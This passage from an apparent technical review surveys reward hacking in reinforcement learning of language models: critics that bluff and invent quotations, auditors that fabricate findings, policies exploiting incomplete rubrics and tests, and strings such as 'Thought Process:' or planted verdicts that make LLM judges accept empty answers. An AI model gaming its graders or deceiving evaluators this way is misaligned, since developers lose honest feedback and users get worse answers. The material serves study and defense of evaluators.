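The critic is rewarded whenever the judge rejects the solution, even if the solution is correct. In early trials without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. Unlike the earlier cases, this reward hacking makes the judge reject correct answers rather than accept wrong ones. It also harms the solver's training, because correct and incorrect solutions earn about the same reward when the judge rejects nearly everything.

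Kenton and colleagues fixed this with a word limit, stated in the prompt and enforced by a penalty that grew with the excess. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar results. At 150 words, the critic began using bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated, but the solver's accuracy stayed stable. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

Training the critic alongside the solver also seems to matter. Preliminary versions that froze the critic or let the judge declare a draw did no better than the baseline without a critic.

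Instructions did not stop the critic from arguing against correct solutions. Its standard prompt told it to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, which it did often early in training but rarely by the end. A prompt that asked for the strongest case against every solution led to the same behavior. In one example from late in training, the critic claimed that a correct solution handled a special case inconsistently. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection, so its own checking still provided some protection.

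That protection depends on the judge's ability. When the judge was weakened so that it could not reason before answering, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed the solver had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver write a rebuttal brought accuracy nearly back to the level of the standard judge with one critique, even though the rebuttals relied on capital letters and accusations. Rebuttals did not help the standard judge.

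In a further experiment, the researchers trained the critic alone, with correct answers available. It learned to label solutions correctly reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the truth. This suggests that the critic's knowledge was not the main limit. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to give a clear signal, or too hard to change.

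### Critics that invent findings

A critic trained by reinforcement learning is itself a policy, and it can exploit whatever evaluator scores its critiques. This also applies to critics trained as a defense to find another model's failures. Rosu and Wang (2026) give an example in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, an article on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. They trained the language model Haiku 4.5 as an auditor that questions another model over many turns and reports any worrying behavior.

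They first tried two pointwise rewards, which score one investigation at a time. One scored how concerning the auditor's findings about ordinary production models were, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings, often by pressuring the model into a confession. The other was a yes-or-no reward on models in which the researchers had planted a hidden behavior through instructions. Under this reward, the auditor became aggressive and manipulative. Across the two rewards, the auditors either made up findings or stated conclusions that their investigations had not established.

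Rosu and Wang then switched to pairwise rewards, where a judge compares two investigations of the same model in the same scenario. These were harder to exploit. But if every model in training has a hidden behavior, an auditor loses no reward by always reporting one. The researchers therefore filled half of each training batch with models that had no planted behavior, and found that including such models was necessary to keep false alarms rare.

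The best auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for audit quality from the larger Opus 4.6. It mostly ran controlled experiments, changing one scenario or wording at a time and comparing the responses, instead of pushing for a confession.

Pairwise comparison does not always help. When Kenton and colleagues asked their judge to choose the better of two solutions to the same mathematics problem, the policy hacked the judge faster than in the baseline. The judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness, and the comparison trained the policy to satisfy those preferences more efficiently. In the auditing study, an unsupported finding may have been easier to recognize next to a careful investigation. Developers can't assume that a pairwise reward is safer without testing it on their own task.

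The format of a critique can also affect what the critic learns. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Less, Evolve More*, trained critics to predict whether a proposed change to a machine-learning program would improve its results, make no difference or worsen them. The labels came from running the programs, so the critic could not earn reward by being persuasive. A critic that reasoned freely still got worse under GRPO, falling from 54.6% accuracy to 40.3% as its analyses became shorter and more superficial. A critic that had to compare the two programs on every criterion in a fixed list improved from 55.6% to 60.7%.

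### Checking the critic's objections

A critic can reach the right verdict for invented reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found this weakness in the reward for their own proof verifier. The verifier reads a proof, lists its problems and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its original reward was

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (1 - |s' - s|)$$

where *s′* is the verifier's score and *s* is the score from a human expert. If the expert gave a proof 0.5 for one missing detail, a verifier that also gave it 0.5 but complained about an error that doesn't exist would earn the full reward. In a pipeline, a judge or a policy reading that complaint would receive false information from an evaluator with a perfect scoring record.

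Shao and colleagues added a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the problems in the verifier's list exist and justify the score. They trained it on expert ratings of such lists, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, which also ranges from 0 to 1. An analysis with the right score but invented problems therefore receives little or no reward.

The average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of scoring accuracy. But the meta-verifier that produced those ratings had also supplied part of the reward, so some of the rise could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly. Ratings from experts whose judgments were not used in the reward would be stronger evidence.

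The researchers also used these checks to train a model that writes proofs and then evaluates its own work:

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\,(0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}})$$

The first term in the brackets is the verifier's score for the proof. The second is high if the policy's own score matches the verifier's and the self-evaluation passes meta-verification. The reward therefore encourages honest self-evaluation, as long as the verifier is right. For example, if a proof is worthless and the verifier gives it 0, a policy that also gives it 0 and explains why earns up to 0.24, while one that gives it a perfect score earns nothing.

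If the verifier wrongly gives the same proof a 1, the incentive reverses. The candid policy's self-assigned score no longer matches the verifier's, so the policy earns only 0.76, while the policy that claims success can earn the full 1 if the meta-verifier misses the error too. The self-evaluation term rewards agreement with the verifier, so it can't protect against the verifier's errors.

Human experts found that the final model trained by the full pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. The model reached these results through a very large search, in which it wrote and refined many proofs and checked each one up to 64 times. The results show that the training did not end in severe reward hacking, but they don't isolate the contribution of meta-verification.

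### Rewarding critiques that improve the answer

Some critics write for the policy instead of a judge, and the policy then revises its answer. Developers could reward such a critic for how good its critique looks, but a sensible critique may still be beyond the policy's ability to carry out. They could instead reward the critic for how much the answer improves, but the policy may improve its answer on a second attempt without any useful advice.

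*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward called TaiScore to deal with both. A judge sees the task, the first answer, the critique and the revision. It considers whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the revision follows the advice, whether the targeted aspect improves, and whether the result still fits the original task. The judge gives a score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward.

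The researchers trained three 8-billion-parameter critics with different rewards and compared the revisions their critiques produced on WritingBench, a test of writing quality. They also tried several controls. Before revision, the answers averaged 72.33 points.

| Feedback given before the revision | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| A generic critique | 1.01 |
| A TaiScore critique written for a different answer | 0.55 |
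| Critic rewarded for how good its critiques look | 1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for any improvement in the answer | 2.11 |
| Critic rewarded with TaiScore | 2.78 |

Revision alone accounts for nearly one point of improvement, which a reward based only on improvement would credit to the critic. A TaiScore critique written for a different answer helps less than no critique, so the gain depends on the specific advice. A much larger critic, with 120 billion parameters but without this training, produced a gain of only 1.49.

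Kim and colleagues then trained the policy to prefer the revised answers to the first ones. The policy's own WritingBench score rose to 75.96 with the TaiScore critic and to 75.63 with the critic rewarded for any improvement, a small difference. Alternating between training the critic and the policy for three rounds raised the score to 76.72. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, human readers preferred the alternating version's answers 36 times and the single-round version's five times.

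TaiScore makes it harder for a critic to earn reward for empty or irrelevant advice, but it relies on a judge to decide whether the answer improved. A second judge from a different developer chose the same best critique for 89.5% of 200 prompts, so the rankings don't seem specific to one model. But if both judges favor confident prose, a critic could still earn a high score by getting the policy to sound more certain.

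## Exploiting rubrics and test suites that check too little

A critic writes new objections to every answer, whereas a rubric or a test suite is a fixed list of checks that developers prepare before training. Grading against such a list can fail because the judge misapplies a check or because the list lacks one. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain includes the criterion "tells the user to call an ambulance". If the judge gives credit to an answer that only suggests seeing a doctor soon, it has made a grading error that a more careful judge would fix. If an answer tells the user to call an ambulance, but only after twenty paragraphs about diet, the judge is right to give credit. A more careful judge would not help in this case, because the rubric has no criterion requiring the urgent advice to come first.

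### Measuring undeserved credit

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI studied both faults in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A training verifier decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the share of the rubric's total weight that those criteria carried. Some runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

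A reference panel of three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades never influenced the reward. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, compared with 92.1% in both fields for GPT-OSS-120B. Most of the errors by GPT-4o-mini, the weaker verifier, favored the policy.

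Every 25 training steps, the researchers graded answers to 300 test questions and calculated the exploitation rate, which is the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{c \in B} w_c}{\sum_{c \in A} w_c}$$

Here *A* is the set of criteria, across all questions, that the training verifier credits now but did not credit 25 steps earlier. *B* is the set of criteria in *A* that all three panel members reject, and *w* is a criterion's weight. For example, if the policy newly earns credit for criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the panel rejects only the first, the rate is 5/10, or 50%.

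| Training verifier | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem. Under the weak verifier, their rate in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Because the rate is a share of new credit, it can rise when real improvements become rarer, even if false credit does not become more common. But the policy trained with the weak verifier also declined on an outside test, HealthBench, which uses medical conversations and rubrics written by physicians. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. With the strong verifier, the policy reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The weak verifier was therefore useful at first, but training for too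 long undid part of the gain while the reward kept rising.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), another Scale AI team, saw the same divergence in *Rubric Dropout* when they trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On a harder version of HealthBench, the score from that judge rose to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then fell.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once. Their panel's judgments are not ground truth, but the panel agreed with medical and science experts about as well as such experts usually agree with each other. Requiring all three panel members to reject a criterion makes the exploitation rate a cautious estimate.

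### Three kinds of false credit

Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues found 53,447 cases in which the training verifier gave credit but no panel member did. They used language models to describe each error and sort it into one of three types. The criteria and answers below are invented examples.

| Type of error | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
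| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | "Recommends ibuprofen and says to take it with food" | Recommends ibuprofen |
| Treating an implied point as stated | 34.6% | "States that a virus causes the illness" | Says that antibiotics won't help |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | "Warns that the drug can damage the kidneys" | Warns of serious side effects |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The first type was common even though the grading instructions required the verifier to refuse credit if any part of a criterion was missing.

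The examples show ordinary incomplete answers that a policy often writes before any training, so even a modest false-positive rate gives training many of them to reinforce.

### A judge's favorite words

A judge may also give credit for vocabulary. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a company's document-review system in which a language model flagged problem clauses in contracts and wrote a rationale for each. A judge compared each rationale with a human reviewer's. A second model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrote the first model's instructions to raise its scores. The optimizer added an instruction to open every rationale with a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate for rationales rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system got no better at identifying problem clauses.

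A case report like this can show that a failure is possible and how it came about, here without anyone telling the optimizer about the judge's preference. It can't show how often the failure happens or whether the same optimizer would do it again. Wahi measured each result once, with models from a single family, on a private system that outsiders can't test. The suites that scored rationales had fewer than 20 cases each. No suite that small can produce both 23.1% and 80.0%, so the two figures must cover different cases or several suites together. The optimizer changed a prompt rather than a model's weights, so the case is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

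Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on a judge's rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer contained certain words. The policy learned to use those words on both datasets, one for instruction following and one for health. After training on the instruction-following dataset, it scored 27.3 on a separate test of that skill, compared with 33.3 after the same training without the bonus and 31.7 before training.

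The bonus was probably larger and more consistent than a real judge's bias toward a word, so the experiment shows what effects such a bias can have but doesn't indicate how much damage to expect. The policy never exploited the bonus for blessing phrases in the instruction data or the one for a particular layout in the health data, perhaps because it rarely produced either on those datasets.

### Correct grading of an incomplete rubric

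To study the second fault, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong verifier and compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 questions. When the panel judged with the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

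| Quality, judged without the rubric | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. Average answer length grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778, and conciseness fell the most.

The reversal may have been exaggerated because the judges working without a rubric were instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer list with several mistakes. The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

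The researchers suspect the problem comes from what the rubrics check. By weight, 90.2% of the criteria rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing. Only 8.6% required the answer to be correct or to avoid something. During training, the share of presence criteria that were satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

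The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false had almost no correlation with meeting these criteria (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims. Testing the explanation would require changing the rubrics and retraining. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria that forbid bad content, or updating the rubric during training.

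### Letting easy points replace the important one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) followed up with such an experiment, but changed how the criteria combine instead of what they require. Most rubric rewards add up the points for separate criteria. If a rubric has ten equal criteria and an answer misses only the one about the ambulance, it scores 0.9. If that criterion belongs to a group of three that gets points only when all three are met, the same answer scores 0.7.

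The researchers first edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the ordinary summed reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

They then trained Qwen3-4B with several rewards. In the table, coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, which resemble the ones in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria from physicians, such as whether the answer makes an emergency referral clear. Neither set of criteria was part of the reward.

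| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Summing the criteria reduced appropriateness by more than half. Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, reversed about a third of the drop. Shorter answers reversed almost none of it, so length alone does not explain the drop.

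However, even the best reward left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model's. This may be partly because the groups' points are still added together, so a policy can make up for failing one group by scoring well on others. The failure clauses in the last row cancel a group's points if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care. Removing them lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points, about the size of the variation between runs. This is weak evidence that adding a few more prohibitions would not solve the problem.

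The effect also depends on the subject. For science, where many criteria require a real derivation, grouping the unchanged criteria recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost. For writing, the ordinary sum raised appropriateness by 16 points.

These results suggest that splitting compound criteria may not be enough to fix the first fault. Splitting "recommends ibuprofen and says to take it with food" into two criteria should stop a verifier from crediting half the advice as the whole. But if the two scores are summed, the policy could earn reward for one half and skip the other. Grading the parts separately and giving reward only when both hold would avoid this, but it would weaken the training signal. When the researchers merged each rubric into a single all-or-nothing group, about two-thirds of the sets of answers that GRPO compares had identical rewards and so taught the policy nothing.

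### Passing the test without finding the rule

Because a test suite is a program, its false positives come from what the tests leave out rather than from misreading an answer, as a judge's might.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model must work out a general rule from examples. For example, if train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual verifier applies the answer to the listed trains and checks the directions, so it also accepts "train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west", which repeats the examples without giving a rule.

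To catch this shortcut, the researchers tested each answer again on a logically equivalent puzzle, in which the trains and cars had new names but the same colors and other properties. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it uses the old train names.

On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano gave 368 answers that passed the first test and failed the second, GPT-5 mini gave 83 at its highest reasoning effort, and GPT-5 gave four. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models gave none. Some of the shortcuts looked like proper rules, such as the rule that a train goes east if it has any of several individually named cars.

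Helff and colleagues attribute the difference between models to reinforcement learning with verifiers, but they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models. OLMo-3 32B, which had this training, took no shortcuts, while a version with more of it took 13.

A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the usual verifier and the other with a verifier that used the renamed puzzles. With the usual verifier, the model's scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The score on the original puzzles then kept climbing while the score on the renamed ones leveled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the other verifier, the gap stayed near zero. Since only the verifier differed, the weak test very probably caused the shortcuts,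 at least for this model and this kind of puzzle.

Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. A policy could still describe each eastbound train by its exact combination of colors and lengths, and that description would still pass after renaming even though it is no more general than a list of those trains. Testing the rule on new trains would catch many such answers.

### Weak tests that did little damage

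Ordinary programming tests also reward wrong answers when the policy hasn't tampered with them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) checked 873 software fixes from a coding agent's training data, all of which had passed their tests. A model reviewing the results of further tests judged 6.9% of the fixes wrong. One fix recognized the tests' random seeds and looked up the expected answers in a table.

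Yet rewarding wrong code does not always harm the policy. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared two rewards for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks. One used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about a hundred new tests per task. After 400 steps, training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, and about half of the programs that passed them but failed the new ones were actually wrong. But on new tasks the two policies differed by only 0.20 points, and the results ruled out a loss of more than about 0.75 points from using the original tests.

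Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, found a similar problem in larger software projects, where at least 26.1% of the distinct fixes that passed the tests were wrong. Adding tests that caught a quarter of these made no detectable difference to the trained model, though the other three-quarters still earned rewards. Tests that rejected correct fixes mattered more. They appeared in 74% of the tasks the model had never solved, and repairing or replacing such tasks improved scores on two sets of new tasks by 2.4 and 2.7 points.

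These results probably differ from the train puzzles because of how widely each shortcut works. Listing the examples works on every puzzle, just as naming extra items works on most medical rubrics, so training can reinforce one habit thousands of times. In the short programming tasks, each wrong program relied on gaps specific to one task's tests. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and untrained models already made the same mistakes. When a correct and a wrong program both pass, they earn the same reward, so GRPO does not reinforce the wrong one over the correct one.

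Experiments on small tasks may also underestimate the danger. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents tests of individual features and held back tests that combined those features. All the frontier agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between their results on the visible and hidden tests grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code.

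## Text that makes an evaluator give the wrong verdict

A language model that grades a program also reads the comments in the code, so a comment saying the program is correct may change its verdict. The same comment has no effect on a test suite, which runs the program and compares the results. A policy graded by a language model can therefore sometimes earn a reward with an answer that contains no attempt at the task.

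### Instructions and answers share one input

A judge usually receives its instructions, the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer as one piece of text, with a label before each part that is itself ordinary text. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge's score as a function of this joined text. The model has learned from examples to treat whatever follows the answer's label as material to grade, but nothing in the software forces it to.

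Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, write the verdict of a yes-or-no judge as

$$F = z_{\text{No}} - z_{\text{Yes}}$$

where the two terms are the model's scores for "No" and "Yes" as its next word. The judge rejects the answer if F is positive. Both scores depend on the whole input, so any word in the answer can shift them. If F is 3 for a wrong answer, the judge favors "No" by about 20 to 1. Extra text that lowers F by more than 3 reverses the verdict, whether or not it has anything to do with the question.

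Researchers have tested three classes of such text:

- A planted verdict claims that the answer is correct, imitates a grader's decision or gives the grader an order. This is a form of prompt injection.
- A content-free string, such as a punctuation mark or the first words of a solution, claims nothing, yet some judges accept it.
- An optimized string comes from a search program that tries many candidates and keeps the ones that change the verdict.

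Some planted text also imitates the labels in the evaluator's input, so that the answer seems to end early and a new part of the input seems to begin. Li and colleagues tried ten strings of this kind on General-Verifier, a small model fine-tuned to compare answers with references. At least one string worked on 32 of 100 competition problems from MATH, but on only 1 of 100 grade-school problems from GSM8K.

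### A policy that stopped after the opening words

A collapsed training run led Zhao, Liu and colleagues to discover content-free strings that fool an LLM judge (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judging each answer against a reference. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of its answers were just "Thought Process:", and another 3% were a single sentence promising to solve the problem step by step. The judge accepted about 90% of these answers.

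Ordinary solutions often begin with such words, so the policy only had to stop writing early, which may be why it found the exploit without help.

The researchers then submitted ten strings as complete answers to a range of judges. Four were each a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were opening words or phrases, including "Solution" in four languages. General-purpose judges were instructed to reject any unclear or incomplete solution. The table gives the average acceptance rate over the ten strings on four of the five datasets, and the highest rate for any one string on any of the five.

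| Judge | Mixed subjects | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 37.3% |
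| General-Verifier | 4.6% | 9.4% | 13.8% | 14.7% | 87.0% |

Acceptance rates differ widely between strings, which the averages don't show. On AIME, a set of harder competition problems, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time and "Solution" 0.1% of the time. A developer who tested only "Solution" would have thought the judge was safe.

Among the Qwen2.5 judges, the models with 32 and 72 billion parameters were easier to fool than those with 7 and 14 billion, which combined low acceptance rates with accurate grading. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's. When they removed the question from the input, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. But it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning,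 a set of open-ended questions, so their explanation can't be complete.

Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts had mixed effects. Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on mixed subjects but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B's rate on GSM8K also rose, from 12.8% to 87.6%. This would fit the same suspicion, since a judge that reasons about an easy problem is likely to solve it.

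These judges date from 2024 and 2025. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu and colleagues also tried their 14 patterns on two Qwen models from 2026. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each string on at most 1.5% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone opening bracket on 84.7% and every other string on at most 3.2%. The input omitted the question and included an instruction to reject nonsense. These measures may have helped with the openers, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B still accepted the bracket on most problems.

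### A more accurate verifier that was easier to exploit

Making a judge more accurate can make reward hacking worse, as Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found for mathematics in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*.

When a rule-based verifier accepted an answer, the answer was right over 99% of the time, but the rules rejected about 14% of correct answers, often because of an unexpected format. The researchers therefore added a second stage, in which a language model checked only the answers the rules had rejected. With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model in this stage, the policy averaged 58.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.1% with rules alone.

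Next, they fine-tuned the second-stage model. On answers that the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. After about 450 training iterations with this verifier, the reward surged, but a held-out audit by GPT-4o showed no matching improvement. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or long gibberish. Benchmark accuracy then fell, and training collapsed.

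The rules almost never accept a wrong answer, but they gave no protection because in this design an answer earns the reward if either stage accepts it. Gibberish always fails the rules and reaches the model, so the pipeline's false-positive rate on gibberish equals the model's. A strict first stage can protect a lenient second one only if answers must pass both.

The best checkpoint from the collapsed run still scored 58.1%, about as well as the run with the ordinary model. Training past that point caused the collapse. Developers without an audit would have seen only a rising reward.

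Huang and colleagues then tested the verifiers with 13 kinds of deceptive answer on about 471 problems. The table shows how often three verifiers accepted six of these kinds.

| Text submitted as the answer | Ordinary model | Fine-tuned model | xVerify-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim of authority that the answer is correct | 21.7% | 35.0% | 0.0% |
| A general explanation of why it is correct | 25.5% | 27.6% | 0.4% |
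| Symbols only | 23.6% | 29.5% | 0.2% |
| Gibberish | 20.8% | 10.6% | 0.2% |
| A verdict in web or document formatting | 13.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% |
| An imitation of the grader's verdict | 5.3% | 16.1% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning raised five of the six rates but halved the rate for gibberish, yet gibberish was one of the two things the policy learned to write. One possible reason is that each rate is an average over many strings, and a policy needs only one that works. Lyu and colleagues found that the rate for a single string could differ from its class average by as much as 67 percentage points.

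The experiment also gave the question to the fine-tuned verifier but not to the ordinary one. Zhao and colleagues found that judges are easier to fool when they are given the question, so some of the added weakness may come from the input instead of the fine-tuning. Having the question isn't enough to make a verifier weak, though, because xVerify was also given it.

A verifier's training data probably matters more than whether it reasons before deciding. Huang and colleagues suggest that verifiers that reason first are more vulnerable because deceptive text can disrupt the reasoning, and xVerify, which gives its verdict directly, fits this explanation. But the general-purpose judges in Zhao and colleagues' main test also answered only "YES" or "NO", and several accepted most of the strings. A direct-verdict judge that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on 160,000 graded answers accepted just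 1.1%. xVerify's developers had also trained it on about 190,000 examples.

### Strings drawn from a judge's own predictions

Zhao and colleagues chose their ten strings by hand, so their results don't show how many others would work. Li and colleagues automated the search with AdvJudge-Zero, a program that starts without any known exploits. It gives a judge a question and has it predict how a solution would begin. It keeps the most likely continuations, from 300 single tokens down to five strings of seven tokens, then submits each one as the whole answer and records whether the judge accepts it. It repeats this process for 50 questions.

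The researchers tested six general-purpose judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on four datasets, 24 combinations in all. The false-positive rate, meaning the share of questions on which at least one string from the whole pool produced a false positive, exceeded 90% in 22 of them. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, the pool held 936 strings. The best single string worked on 32.7% of the questions, the best ten together covered 61.5%, and all 936 covered 99.85%. Across the study, the median rate for a single string was 30.3%.

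The 90% figure therefore shows that nearly every question has some weak point, which is useful to know when testing a judge. It doesn't show that a policy could earn the reward 90% of the time with a single string.

The rates were also lower when the string followed a short wrong answer instead of replacing it. Omni-Judge, a specialized mathematics judge, accepted the wrong answer with at least one string on 58.1% of questions, compared with 27.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and 23.0% for Qwen3-30B. Three other general-purpose judges stayed at or below 8%. Without an added string, the judges accepted at most 2% of these wrong answers.

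Judges were also vulnerable to different kinds of strings. The researchers excluded every string that contained formatting marks, role names or words such as "answer" and "yes". On the remaining strings discovered with other model families, Omni-Judge's rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, so most of its weakness was to recognizable artifacts that software could strip out. Qwen3-30B's rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%. A single everyday interjection made it accept between 50% and 87% of answers, depending on the dataset, and a filter can't delete ordinary words without damaging legitimate answers.

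### What policies write without help

Li and colleagues argue that a policy could plausibly write the strings they found, because the strings have low perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between at each token. Their strings had perplexities from about 1 to 100, compared with a million to a hundred million for strings from a search that follows the judge's gradients.

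Even within the lower perplexity range, the chance that a model writes a given string varies widely. A string of *n* tokens with perplexity *P* has a probability of 1/*P*<sup>*n*</sup>. A model would write a given four-token string about once in 10,000 answers if its perplexity is 10, and about once in 100 million if it is 100. One of Lyu and colleagues' training runs, with 76,800 answers, would probably contain the string several times at a perplexity of 10 and never at 100. Perplexity also depends on the prompt and the model, which may differ from the prompt and policy used in training.

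Training runs give better evidence. Li and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on mathematics problems, without showing it any of the strings. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, five of ten runs collapsed on MATH and three of ten on GSM8K.

The policy mostly exploited the judge with empty answers, which are simpler than the strings in the pool. Of the 13,190 wrong answers that the judge accepted in these 20 runs, 88% were empty. A single run accounted for over 40% of the total, so that percentage is a poor guide to a typical run. The policy also wrote a few hundred answers that resembled strings in the pool, such as repeated chat headings. In one MATH run, it wrote coherent solutions for about 150 steps and was producing empty answers by step 170.

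A larger policy with 7 billion parameters exploited the same judge less. In three runs, the judge accepted 96, 164 and 191 wrong answers, and about 85% of the answers it accepted were right.

The searched strings were a poor guide to which judge would fail in training:

| Judge | MATH questions on which some string worked | Collapsed training runs with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
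| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 5 of 10 |
| Omni-Judge | 99.4% | None |
| General-Verifier | 0.0% | 5 of 5 |

The policy never wrote the formatting artifacts that fool Omni-Judge, and Omni-Judge correctly rejected empty answers. General-Verifier resisted the test strings but had a different flaw. When the policy's answer broke off before reaching a result, the verifier sometimes supplied an answer in its explanation and then accepted it. About half of the policy's outputs earned a reward this way. Omni-Judge's flaw therefore had a high false-positive rate, but the policy had almost no propensity to exploit it. General-Verifier's flaw could not be found by testing it with strings from another source.

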